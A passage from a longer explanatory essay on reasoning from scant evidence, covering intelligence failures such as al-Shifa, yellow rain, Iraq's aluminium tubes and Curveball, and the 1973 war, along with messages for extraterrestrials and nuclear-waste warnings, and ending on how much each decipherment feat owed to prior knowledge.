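On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later, the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, the CIA had reported that soil from near the plant contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve gas VX. Other reports said that Osama bin Laden was helping to finance the plant. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Strikes Afghanistan and Sudan, Claims Sudanese Target CW-Related* (1998) records that officials told reporters EMPTA had no commercial use, did not occur naturally and was not a by-product.

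The sample could show only that EMPTA had been in that soil. Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that it could show this only for a date months before the attack. Officials also inferred that the plant made the chemical and that bin Laden could obtain the product. If they were 80% sure that EMPTA had been in the soil, and 80% sure of each later claim given the ones before it, they should have been only 51% sure of all three.

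The chemical might have passed through the plant, been stored there, or come from somewhere else in the city. A former al-Qaeda member, Jamal al-Fadl, later testified that colleagues had told him of chemical weapons work in another part of Khartoum in 1993 or 1994. Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who had served on the National Security Council staff, cite this testimony in The New York Review of Books to defend the strike, but concede that it raises the possibility that the strike hit the wrong target.

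The test itself could have been mistaken. A former army specialist suggested that a laboratory might confuse EMPTA with fonofos, an insecticide. In *Oooops?*, a series of posts to internet discussion groups, the chemist Bizzigotti (1998) thought this possible in a hurried field test but unlikely with standard laboratory instruments. Bizzigotti considered EMPTA strong evidence of a weapons programme, but relied on press accounts of the analysis. Even a good laboratory can't tell whether somebody contaminated the soil before it arrived. Benjamin and Simon accept that a lone operative with a bag of soil could hardly prove that nobody had tampered with it.

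### What a positive test is worth

An example with invented figures shows why one positive result may not be enough. Suppose 2% of suspicious factories make chemical weapons. A test detects 95% of those that do, but gives a positive result for 5% of the others. Among 1,000 factories, 20 make weapons and the test finds 19 of them. It also raises 49 false alarms among the 980 innocent ones. Only 19 of the 68 positive results, or 28%, are correct.

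The likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19, so the test is quite informative. It moves the odds from 1:49 to 19:49, but the prior was so low that the factory is still probably innocent. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumptions | Probability that the factory makes weapons |
|---|---|
| Prior of 2%, one positive test | 28% |
| Prior of 20%, one positive test | 83% |
| Prior of 2%, two independent positive tests | 88% |
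| Prior of 2%, two positive tests that share the same errors | 28% |
| Prior of 2%, one positive test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% | 95% |

Much of the argument about al-Shifa concerns these assumptions. The strike's defenders start from a higher prior, because bin Laden was seeking chemical weapons and had close ties to the Sudanese government. They also put the false-alarm rate near zero, because nothing innocent seemed to explain EMPTA. But that rate also has to include mistakes in collecting, carrying and labelling the soil, and in the laboratory.

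Benjamin and Simon quote Paul Pillar, a former CIA counterterrorism official, who wrote that samples from other suspicious sites in Sudan did not contain the chemical. So the test did not react to everything, but each extra site tested was another chance of a false alarm. If the test gave a false alarm at 5% of innocent sites, testing ten of them would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

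After the strike, the plant's owner paid for tests of samples from the ruins. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reports that European laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product, EMPA. One laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and recovered less than 2% of it after five days. EMPA should last far longer. British scientists had found a similar breakdown product of the nerve gas sarin in a Kurdish village four years after a chemical attack.

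The absence of EMPA is therefore evidence against production at the plant. A laboratory reportedly analysed the CIA's sample a month after its collection. Because EMPTA breaks down rapidly, very little should have remained by then unless the soil had originally contained a great deal or something had slowed the breakdown.

In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Benjamin objected that the owner was suing the United States, that firefighters and seasonal rain had washed the site, and that nobody had published the full findings. These are good reasons to give the negative tests less weight, but they don't strengthen the CIA's single positive result. The 9/11 Commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the agency's assessment, although President Clinton and several senior officials still insisted it was right.

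Mary McCarthy, who was responsible for intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, initially warned that the government needed "much better intelligence" on the plant before considering any options. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, considered what would happen if the United States spared the plant and somebody then released nerve gas in the New York subway. When the possible harm is that great, a government might reasonably act on a probability of 28%. But after the strike, an intelligence official told reporters that the United States knew "with high confidence" that the plant produced the chemical.

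### Bees over Thailand

In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of chemical warfare in South-east Asia. Hmong villagers had described a yellow material falling from the sky, and some laboratories found poisons called trichothecene mycotoxins in samples of this "yellow rain". Meselson (1983) discusses an analysis that found about 50 parts per million of each of three such toxins, and 265 parts per million of a related compound. Common fungi produce all of them, so their presence didn't show that anyone had manufactured them.

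Microscopic examination showed that the yellow spots were mainly pollen, which would be a poor way to spread poison. Many of the grains were hollow. Giant Asian honey bees digest the protein inside pollen grains and excrete the shells, according to the magazine Distillations. A weapon that produced these spots would therefore have required large amounts of pollen that bees had already digested.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist at Yale, went to Thailand to find out whether bees could produce such showers. A swarm about 50 feet overhead defecated on them for five minutes, leaving about 200 spots per square metre on their clothes and Land Rover, according to the newspaper report *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*. Ashton, Meselson and colleagues also found that Hmong descriptions of yellow rain fitted bee faeces.

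Turing recognised that Bayes' rule can compare only the explanations somebody has thought of. A sudden shower of yellow spots looks like strong evidence of an attack to someone who has never heard of mass bee flights. Once that person considers bees as a possible cause, the spots hardly favour either explanation.

The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy* reports that the US government had also collected leaves, rocks, blood and urine as evidence from the sites of alleged attacks. Some academic experts said these contained higher levels of the toxins than occur naturally in Asia. A State Department official called the bee theory "pure speculation".

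Bee faeces can explain the spots but not the toxins in blood. To interpret those toxins, analysts needed to know how much they would find in people and plants where nobody had reported an attack. Meselson's team found no significant difference in toxin levels between leaves with yellow spots and plants elsewhere in the region. Ashton and colleagues urged governments to publish their laboratory studies so that other scientists could assess them.

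### Tubes that fitted two theories

American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and had biological weapons. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

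The nuclear judgement depended mainly on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Department of Energy thought this unlikely, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The table compares the two explanations.

| What analysts knew | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If the tubes were for rockets |
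|---|---|---|
| Iraq wanted a high-strength alloy | The alloy was suitable | Iraq's own Nasser 81 rocket used it, as did rockets from 14 other countries |
| Diameter and wall thickness | Workable but inefficient | The same as in the Nasser 81 |
| Very precise specifications | Iraq's earlier centrifuges had needed even greater precision | Inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when copying a design |
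| Price of up to $17.50 each | An ordinary price, since an American maker quoted $19.27 for less precise tubes | Equally ordinary |
| Iraq said they were for rockets | A cover story | The truth |

Most of these facts barely distinguish between the two explanations, but the dimensions clearly favour rockets. The Department of Energy also noted that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from such tubes to produce one weapon a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, more than any country developing nuclear weapons this way had ever run.

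Analysts passed up easy ways to check their theory. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The CIA also had copies of documents about a supposed uranium deal with Niger for months before it examined them properly. The documents turned out to be forgeries, and one mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

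Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. An honest government and a lying one would both have said so, so the statement should not have changed the odds that the tubes were for centrifuges. Some analysts took it as a sign of concealment. The WMD Commission concluded that for some analysts the centrifuge theory had become one that "literally could not be disproved".

The analysts did have reason to be suspicious because they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, partly because Iraq had hidden it well. That experience justified a higher prior. But they also used it to dismiss the evidence that the tubes were for rockets, so they counted the same lesson twice. After the invasion, CIA analysts accepted that rockets were the most likely use.

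### A hundred reports from one man

The judgement about biological weapons relied mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated almost 100 of his reports about mobile laboratories for making biological agents. The foreign intelligence service that questioned him would not give the Americans direct access to him. The 2002 estimate said with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, although earlier assessments had said that it could have them.

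A hundred reports from one person are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent reports, because they can all be false for the same reason. Suppose there was a 10% chance that somebody like Curveball would invent the laboratories if none existed. His story could then multiply the odds that they existed by at most ten, however many reports he made.

Three other people seemed to confirm the story, each in a single report. One of them later withdrew his account. Intelligence officers had declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but the DIA never recalled his report, and analysts began using it again in July. The third also described laboratories on trucks and railway cars, but the commission's public report gives few details about him.

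In 2003, American forces found two trailers that looked like mobile laboratories. When officials showed photographs of them to Curveball, he recognised parts similar to those he had described. His recognition added little evidence, because he was only confirming his own story. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. It found no evidence of a mobile biological weapons programme, and in May 2004 the CIA formally declared Curveball's reporting a fabrication.

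The same problem had arisen before the strike on al-Shifa. Senior State Department officials believed they had independent confirmation of the VX claim, but the 9/11 Commission thought that they and the White House staff were probably relying on the same report.

### An exercise on the Suez Canal

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973. The head of Israeli military intelligence had warned of war at 4.30 that morning, but expected it to start at 6 p.m. The army therefore had nine and a half hours to prepare instead of thirteen and a half, and it had not yet mobilised its reserves.

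Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), put much of the blame on "the conception", the theory that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to attack Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. Analysts who believed both parts could dismiss threatening moves on either front because Egypt lacked the aircraft.

In the days before Egypt and Syria attacked, Israeli analysts received numerous warnings and saw unprecedented numbers of troops facing Israel. They decided that Egypt was holding an exercise and Syria was taking defensive measures. This explanation was plausible because Egypt had held similar exercises before, but it was also what the attackers wanted Israel to believe. The day before the war, the intelligence branch still gave an attack a "low probability".

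An analyst with a strong prior belief that war is unlikely can dismiss a whole series of warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of war is 1% and that five independent signs appear, each three times as likely before an attack as during an exercise. Together they multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the probability to 71%. An analyst who explains away each sign as it arrives stays at 1%. Real signs are rarely independent, since one large exercise could cause several of them, so 71% would be too high, but the probability should still have risen.

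Other writers explain the failure differently. Brookings' *The Fog of Certainty* emphasises overconfidence after Israel's quick victory in 1967. According to a summary in The Wilson Quarterly (2014), the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph thinks Israel's leaders put too much faith in a secret system for collecting intelligence. If they expected it to detect preparations for war, hearing nothing from it would have reassured them. These explanations are compatible with the commission's. The commission also criticised the head of intelligence for not using additional measures available to him and for promising the army that he could always warn it in time.

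The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that the commission's two retired generals had outdated military knowledge. Only hours before agreeing to serve, one of them, Yigael Yadin, had asked whether Prime Minister Golda Meir would give him a cabinet post. This is a reason to be cautious about how the commission divided the blame, particularly as it praised Meir's decision to mobilise, but less of a reason to doubt that analysts explained the warnings away.

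### Do the remedies work?

The Agranat Commission noted that only one organisation in Israel assessed intelligence for the whole government. Having several does not always prevent mistakes. The United States had 15 intelligence agencies in 2002, and two of them correctly doubted the centrifuge theory. But one of the two, the Department of Energy, still agreed on very thin evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Its analyst later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

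Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, proposed a more systematic method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). An analyst lists all the reasonable explanations and the evidence in a table, then judges how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then tries to reject explanations instead of seeking support for a favourite. The table of facts about the aluminium tubes is a small example.

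Experiments have given the method little support. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave two groups of analysts a probability problem after teaching one group the method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's final answers were slightly more accurate. Simple arithmetic helped much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to be consistent with one another and then combined different analysts' answers, which cut the average error by 61%.

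Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use Heuer's method or not. The analysts assigned to use it did not follow all the steps, and the evidence that it reduced their bias towards a favoured explanation was mixed. The method's table also has no obvious place for the prior, so an analyst could fill it in correctly and still make the mistake in the factory example.

Language models could fill in such tables quickly and suggest explanations people have missed. But Talreja and colleagues found that models identifying where photographs were taken sometimes invented details to fit their answers, and an invented detail in the table would be treated as evidence. Consulting several models may not help if they learned from the same texts, just as Curveball's later reports could not confirm his first.

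### Famous successes and famous failures

Rejewski, Tutte and Herivel are famous because they succeeded. If 100 teams each had a 5% chance of solving a problem, about five would succeed, and a history of those five would make their methods look far more reliable than they were. The best-known feats therefore can't show how often people succeed with so little data. A readable message or a factory's records can still confirm that a particular answer was correct.

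The known failures are a selected sample too, because governments hold inquiries into disasters and keep many successes secret. Benjamin and Simon write that the CIA and its partners broke up several terrorist cells after the embassy bombings, in countries whose leaders were afraid to reveal that they had cooperated.

One way to avoid both kinds of selection is to score all of an agency's forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, did this with 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from those that would not. Their forecasts were also well calibrated, meaning that events they gave, say, an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time. Their remaining errors came mostly from too little confidence, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more for policy.

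These results come from one country's analysts, and they don't rule out occasional disasters. An agency that correctly gives each of 50 possible wars a 2% chance should expect about one to happen. A surprise attack therefore doesn't prove that a low estimate was unreasonable, so the case against Israel's analysts in 1973 depends on the warnings they received and explained away.

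## Can a message be understood by someone who shares no culture with its sender?

Codebreakers rely on what they already know about the sender. A reader who shares no culture with the sender lacks this background knowledge, so the message must supply it. The best-known attempts to write such a message are those meant for extraterrestrials. No reply has arrived, so only people have tested whether these messages can be understood.

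### Lincos

In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published the design of Lincos (from *lingua cosmica*), a language for any intelligent being that can receive radio signals. The sender starts with a long series of examples, introducing each new signal among others that the receiver should already understand.

| Subject | What the sender transmits | What the reader should work out |
|---|---|---|
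| Counting | Five pulses, a new signal, three pulses | The signal means "is greater than" |
| Algebra | A question signal and the equation 2x = 5 | The question asks for the value of x |
| Time | A long pulse, the signal *Sec* and a number | *Sec* is a unit of time, and the number gives the pulse's length |
| Behaviour | Two new signals, *Ha* and *Hb*, with the signal *Inq* between them, followed by a question; then the same with *Ha* and *Hb* swapped, followed by the answer | Ha and Hb are individuals talking to each other |

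In one Lincos conversation, Ha asks Hb which x makes 4x equal to 10. Hb answers 10/4, and Ha responds *Mal*, meaning "bad". When Hb eventually answers 5/2, Ha responds *Ben*, meaning "good". Since 10/4 is correct and Lincos has separate signals for true and false, the reader should conclude that *Mal* expresses disapproval and that Ha wanted the fraction in its lowest terms.

One example is never enough to fix a meaning. Five pulses followed by three could illustrate "is greater than", "is two more than" or "is not equal to". Seven followed by three rules out "is two more than", but no true example of "is greater than" can rule out "is not equal to". The reader has to notice that the smaller number never comes first. If the signal meant "is not equal to" and the sender chose the order at random, it would come first half the time. Ten examples with the larger number first therefore give a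 likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, in favour of "is greater than".

Mathematics works like a crib in these lessons, because the reader already knows that five is more than three and can use this to learn the notation. The lessons about behaviour are riskier, since the reader may never have met anything like a human conversation.

### The Arecibo message

In November 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico transmitted a message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. The astronomer Frank Drake and colleagues designed the message, mainly to demonstrate what the newly upgraded telescope could do. It consisted of 1,679 bits, which the telescope sent in less than three minutes by switching between two frequencies.

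The message has 1,679 bits, and 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73. Apart from a single line, the bits can therefore fill only two rectangles, one with rows of 23 bits and one with rows of 73. Rows of 73 look like a jumble, but rows of 23 form a picture that shows the numbers from 1 to 10, the chemistry of DNA, a double helix, a person, the solar system and the telescope.

The early parts help explain the later ones. After the numbers, the message lists 1, 6, 7, 8 and 15, the atomic numbers of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus. The next part describes each component of DNA by listing how many atoms of each element it contains, in the same order. For example, 7, 5, 0, 1, 0 means seven atoms of hydrogen, five of carbon and one of oxygen. The message gives the person's height as 14 wavelengths of the radio signal, which is 1.76 metres. Anyone who receives the signal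 can measure its wavelength, so they can work out the height without knowing any human units.

Even so, the reader has to make several correct assumptions:

- The message is complete. If one bit were missing, the remaining 1,678 would form only a useless rectangle of 2 by 839.
- The bits form a flat picture.
- The numbers are binary, and most of them run from top to bottom with a marker at the foot.
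- A number beside a drawing describes it. The number on one side of the person is a height, but the number on the other side is the population of the Earth.

### Common ground and conventions

Any civilisation that builds a radio telescope can presumably count and knows some physics. Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, consider this assumption reasonable and suggest that a message might use science and mathematics to establish common ground. Callimahos, in *Communications Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, also assumed that all higher life forms have sight or an equivalent. If so, a sender could simplify the problem by transmitting pictures line by line, as television does.

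Critics of this view accept that the facts are universal but point out that ways of representing them are not. The digits of π, for example, depend on the number base, and they look random to a reader who doesn't recognise them. Zenil and colleagues add that natural processes can produce approximations of π, so receiving it would not prove that anyone had sent it. They also think that the pictures in the Arecibo message depend almost completely on human visual conventions. In the drawing of the solar system, the Earth is out of line with the other planets and closer to the person, to show where the senders live. This kind of pointing is also a convention, and a reader could as easily conclude that the planet has an unusual orbit.

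Another limitation of shared knowledge is that the reader learns nothing new from it. Douglas Vakoch, who heads an organisation that promotes messages to extraterrestrials, said in Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* that he would be very disappointed to learn only that aliens knew quadratic equations. A sender can use mathematics to teach the notation, but the reader cannot easily check any new information the sender adds.

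### Two tests on people

In the early 1960s Drake composed a trial message of 551 bits that formed a picture when arranged in a 19 × 29 grid. The picture included a person, the solar system, and atoms of carbon and oxygen. Drake sent the message to the handful of people who had attended a 1961 meeting about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. His daughter recalls in Scientific American that only one of them, the engineer Bernard Oliver, worked out how to decode it. Oliver showed that he had understood the format by replying with his own binary message, a picture of a martini glass with an olive.

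Drake later gave the Arecibo message to colleagues, and none of them could interpret it, according to Scientific American. They shared Drake's culture and much of his scientific knowledge, so a reader without either would presumably find the message harder to interpret. However, people who had received a real signal would try for much longer than colleagues solving a puzzle.

A larger test began on 24 May 2023, when a European Space Agency spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message. The artist Daniela de Paulis designed it with the programmer Giacomo Miceli and the astronomer Roy Smits for a project called A Sign in Space. They ruled out a message based on language and hesitated to use even mathematics, because societies represent it differently.

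Three observatories recorded the signal, and the public could download the data. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that an online community of 5,000 people took ten days to complete the first task, separating the message from the spacecraft's ordinary transmissions. It helped that they knew when the signal had arrived and could compare it with earlier transmissions. The result was a black image with five clusters of white dots, which they called the Starmap.

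Decoding the image took another year. People suggested Morse code, braille, molecules and a map of the stars. The SETI Institute, a partner in the project, reported that no interpretation had become dominant. One participant, Gonzalo José Carracedo Carballal, described having to stop and ask whether a pattern was really there or "you're just projecting".

Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli sent in the solution on 7 June 2024. De Paulis's *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* quotes their explanation. The image was the starting point for a cellular automaton, a procedure that changes a grid of cells by repeating a simple rule:

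1. Divide the image into squares of two cells by two.
2. If a square contains exactly one white dot, move the dot one cell anticlockwise.
3. Shift the boundaries of the squares by one cell in both directions and repeat.

After 6,625 rounds, the 625 dots form diagrams of five amino acids, building blocks of proteins. Blocks of 1, 6, 7 and 8 dots stand for atoms of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and lines between them stand for chemical bonds. One round later, the picture starts to break up.

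The Chaffins could hardly have read this into the image. The procedure is reversible, so different starting images always lead to different results, and so it can't turn most images into something meaningful. There are about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways to place 625 dots in an image of that size, and hardly any of them are neat diagrams of molecules. Choosing when to stop the procedure gave the Chaffins only about 13 bits of freedom, and they took the condition in the second step from instructions at the start of the message.

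We can still learn little from the test about readers who share no culture with the sender. Ken Chaffin found the diagrams "absolutely obvious", as did a friend who was a chemist, because they use the single and double lines that human chemists draw. It was also unclear what the senders meant by sending amino acids. ESA compares them to the ingredients of a recipe that people still have to interpret, and a report carried by the TV station KVIA in October 2024 called the meaning a mystery.

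### Finding the layout by compression

Zenil and colleagues have tried to recover the layout of a message without knowing how the sender encoded it. When the message is split into rows of the right length, the parts of a vertical line fall directly below one another, and a computer can describe the picture more briefly than when the wrong length breaks up the line. Tutte had earlier used the same principle on the Lorenz keystream.

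One program tries many row lengths for a message and estimates the complexity of each resulting picture. It cuts each picture into small blocks and counts a block as simple if many short computer programs produce it. In a test on 102 photographs and drawings, the picture with the correct dimensions had the lowest estimated complexity about 80% of the time.

The row length inferred for a message can depend on how the score is calculated. In *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026) tried row lengths from 10 to 100 bits on the Arecibo message. The raw score was lowest at 11, which is wrong. After they adjusted the score for the shape of the picture, it was lowest at 23, the correct length. They chose this adjustment after an exploratory search, so they had some freedom to find the answer they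 already knew. A separate comparison with shuffled versions of the message also favoured 23, and a result that strong would occur by chance in only about one in 200 searches.

Errors in transmission soon hide the layout:

| Bits flipped | Correct row length ranked first | Correct row length in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 100% |
| 3% | 54% | 93% |
| 5% | 42% | 85% |
| 10% | 18% | 44% |
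| 15% | 9% | 19% |

The method also fails if the sender has compressed the message as far as possible, because the bits then look random in any arrangement. Shannon advised people who wanted secrecy to remove redundancy, but a sender who wants a stranger to understand should keep or add it.

A related paper, *Non-Random Data Encodes its Geometric and Topological Dimensions* (2024), gives mathematical conditions under which a receiver can reconstruct a message with no knowledge of the sender's encoding. But its conclusion holds only as messages become very long, and Zenil and Uthamacumaran have not shown that any of the historical texts they study meets the conditions. "Reconstruct" here means only putting the data back into the right shape. Picking one row length out of 91 takes 6.5 bits of information, and the receiver still has to work out what the picture shows.

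In *Local Compositional Complexity*, Mahon (2025) argues that low complexity is a poor sign of a message, since a blank signal has the lowest complexity of all. Mahon's measure divides the shortest description of the data into a structured part and a random remainder, and counts only the structured part. Noise and simple repetition both score low, while the Arecibo message scores highest when its bits are arranged in rows of 23. Rows of 22 score next highest, and they make the picture slant but leave it partly recognisable. Mahon assumes that messages consist of small neighbouring parts that combine into larger ones, as words combine into phrases. He argues that some such assumption is unavoidable, because otherwise any string of bits could have any meaning.

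### When the listener can check the result

In 2008 the computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan proposed a theory of communication without a shared language. In their theory, the listener has a goal and must be able to check whether the conversation has achieved it, but doesn't need to know what the speaker means.

Suppose the listener wants the factors of a very large number, and a stranger with a powerful computer can find them. The listener tries all possible programs for talking to the stranger, starting with the shortest, and runs each for a limited time. Whenever a program interprets a reply as a pair of factors, the listener multiplies them. If the product is the original number, the listener has the factors, whether or not the program interpreted the stranger's language correctly.

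Trying programs one after another works if the stranger is helpful, meaning that at least one program could get the answer whatever the listener has already sent. Juba and Sudan proved that this approach works for a large class of problems, but not for those whose answers the listener cannot verify. It can also be extremely slow. If the shortest successful program is 100 bits long, the listener may have to try about 10³⁰ programs. No general method can avoid this, because the stranger might respond only to a password of that length.

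*Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) summarises work that extends the idea to other goals. An imaginary referee decides whether a conversation has succeeded, and the listener needs "sensing", an ability to predict the referee's verdict. The theory would be hard to apply to a message from the stars, because its readers could not try out thousands of replies on a sender 25,000 light-years away and might have no way to sense success. The Chaffins could recognise a molecule when it appeared, but nothing in the image could confirm a theory about why somebody had sent it.

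### Warnings for the next 10,000 years

Designing warnings for nuclear waste is easier in one respect, because the readers will be human. But the waste stays dangerous for longer than any known language has remained in use. In 1993 Sandia National Laboratories published proposals by two teams of experts for marking the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository deep under the New Mexico desert. The markers had to work for 10,000 years, discouraging people from digging or drilling there.

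The teams proposed several levels of message, from a simple sign that people had built something there to a detailed account of the waste. The written warnings would be in the six official languages of the United Nations and in Navajo, with space for later generations to add their own. A reader who knew one of these languages could use it to decipher the others, as Champollion used the Greek on the Rosetta Stone. If each of the seven had an independent 10% chance of remaining readable, there would be a 52% chance that at least one did. The real chances are not independent, since a disaster that wiped out one language could easily wipe out several.

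Proposals for marking a nuclear waste site included warnings for people who knew none of the languages on the markers. Some used faces showing horror or sickness, and others used huge spikes or jagged earthworks to make the place feel dangerous. One team wanted the whole site to convey that "this place is not a place of honor". Facial expressions probably depend less on culture than symbols do. A skull and crossbones, for example, can mean poison or pirates, and in medieval Christian art a skull below the cross stood for Adam.

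A series of pictures could show someone digging, touching the waste and falling ill. But read in the opposite direction, the same pictures show a sick person who touches the waste and recovers. Adding a child who grows up from one picture to the next would show the order in which to read them, because all human readers know that people don't grow younger.

Even a reader who understands the warning may not believe it. Some Egyptian tombs carried curses against intruders, and robbers broke into tombs anyway. A huge monument might also suggest that something valuable lies underneath. Some people have therefore argued for leaving such sites unmarked, though a crew drilling for oil or water would then have no warning.

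## How much of each feat came from knowledge the analyst already had?

There is rarely a single number for how much of a feat came from prior knowledge, because evidence and prior knowledge are often informative only in combination. With a one-time pad, for example, the ciphertext alone reveals nothing about the message except its length, and the key alone reveals no more, but someone who has both can read every letter. It is more useful to list what the analysts knew beforehand and ask what they could have inferred without it.

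The table separates knowledge of how a system works (structure), of what is typical (statistics) and of particular facts about the target.

| Feat | Data | Structure | Statistics | Particular facts | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma wiring, 1932 | 60 to 80 message openings a day | General design of the machine | Operators liked keys such as aaa | Two months of plugboard settings | A real message in a German manual |
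| Lorenz wheels, 1941–42 | 3,976 characters of keystream | How teleprinter ciphers add symbols | Common German phrases | Two messages had the same opening letters | All five streams fitted |
| Enigma message MVUEH, 2026 | 82 letters | The complete machine | Letter patterns of German | A place name in a related message | The rest of the text and the header |
| German tank production, 1943 | About 1,200 chassis numbers and other markings | Factories number products in order | How fast parts wear out | Makers' names and codes | German records |
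| Smart-card key | 4,000 power recordings | Published design of the cipher | Power use varies with the data | The plaintexts | The key works on other messages |
| Road in Galicia | One street scene | How the game picks scenes | Typical houses, trees and signs | None | The game shows the location |
| Author of a review, 2026 | One review | How peer review works | How researchers write | Individual researchers' other work | Conference records |
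| Linear B, 1952 | Palace accounts on clay | How syllabic scripts work | How related words change their endings | Cretan town names and Greek words | Drawings on the tripod tablet |
| Starmap, 2024 | One image with 625 dots | Cellular automata | None | How chemists draw molecules | Five recognisable amino acids |

In every case, the analysts already knew something about the structure of what they were studying. Having a lot of data can sometimes make up for not knowing particular facts. For example, an attacker who measures a smart card 4,000 times doesn't need to know anything about its owner. But a model can name the author of a single review only if it already has information about that person's work.

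### Taking the knowledge away

The first step in breaking Enigma required no knowledge of German. On any one day, two message openings with the same first letter also had the same fourth letter. Among 70 openings, about 46 would start with a letter that had already come up, so a reader could predict their fourth letters. Random letters would match all 46 predictions with a probability of 1 in 26⁴⁶, so the matches provide 216 bits of evidence for a pattern. Someone who didn't know that the intercepts were language could find the pattern by comparing columns. But they would have to think of a rotor machine to explain it, and to separate the six substitutions as Rejewski did, they would also have to know that lazy people choose keys such as aaa.

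Suppose an analyst has a complete Enigma but knows no German. They could still identify the correct setting, though not understand the message, because that setting produces text in which some letters are much more common than others. If German resembles English, letter frequencies alone supply about half a bit per letter, compared with 3.2 bits for everything a fluent reader knows. The key contains 76.5 bits, so the analyst would need about 150 letters instead of 24, or perhaps 250 if they had to estimate the frequencies from the same text.

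The same analyst could probably have picked out the right solution to MVUEH. Its 14-letter crib left about 170 false solutions. Distinguishing the right solution from these takes 7.4 bits, and letter frequencies supply about 34 bits over the remaining 68 letters.

An analyst would be much worse off without knowledge of the machine than without knowledge of the language. Someone who knew Enigma's general design but not its wiring would need another 308 bits, or about 385 in total. An 82-letter message provides only 262 bits, even to a fluent reader of German.

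Estimating the number of tanks from serial numbers depends even more on a single piece of knowledge, that the tanks were numbered consecutively. Without it, an analyst could take 19, 40, 42 and 60 for weights, inspection codes or random labels. The gap formula would still suggest a maximum of about 74, but the analyst would have no reason to read that as the number of tanks.

More data could partly make up for this. If ten tyres made in different months have serial numbers that rise with the date, the chance of that order arising at random is one in 3.6 million, so the analyst would have good reason to think the factory numbered its tyres in sequence. But this test requires the dates, which the wartime analysts could read only after working out the makers' letter codes.

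### Changing the knowledge but not the data

Ancient scripts offer a rough test of how much it helps to know a related language. According to the Long Now Foundation, scholars long took Maya writing for cartoonish pictures of universal ideas. Decipherment really began when they accepted that it might record ancestors of the languages Maya people still speak, and they can now read 85% of the signs without having found a bilingual text like the Rosetta Stone. Knowing a related language is not always enough, however. Scholars know that the language of Easter Island's Rongorongo script is related to the one islanders speak today, and about 12,000 characters survive, but nobody has produced a convincing decipherment.

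Anthropic gave several models the same photographs and attributed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 5 to better vision and knowledge of the world. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate knowledge. But general ability is unlikely to explain the lead, because Opus 5 did better at an engineering task, writing software to steer a simulated drone to a vehicle. Its drones reached the vehicle on 20% of launches, compared with 13% for Mythos Preview's.

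An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave one model pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's account of relativistic mass and Lorentz's theory of the aether, and had it pick the one that reinterpreted what scientists already knew. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names, but in 48% when neutral labels replaced them and nothing else changed. Guessing would give 50%.

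Relativity was the exception, with 100% accuracy in both conditions, because the model could recognise the formula whatever its symbols were called. Accuracy also fell, from 83% to 25%, on the two of the five episodes that the researchers had invented, so memory of famous episodes can't be the whole explanation. The names evidently carried useful meaning even when there was no history to remember.

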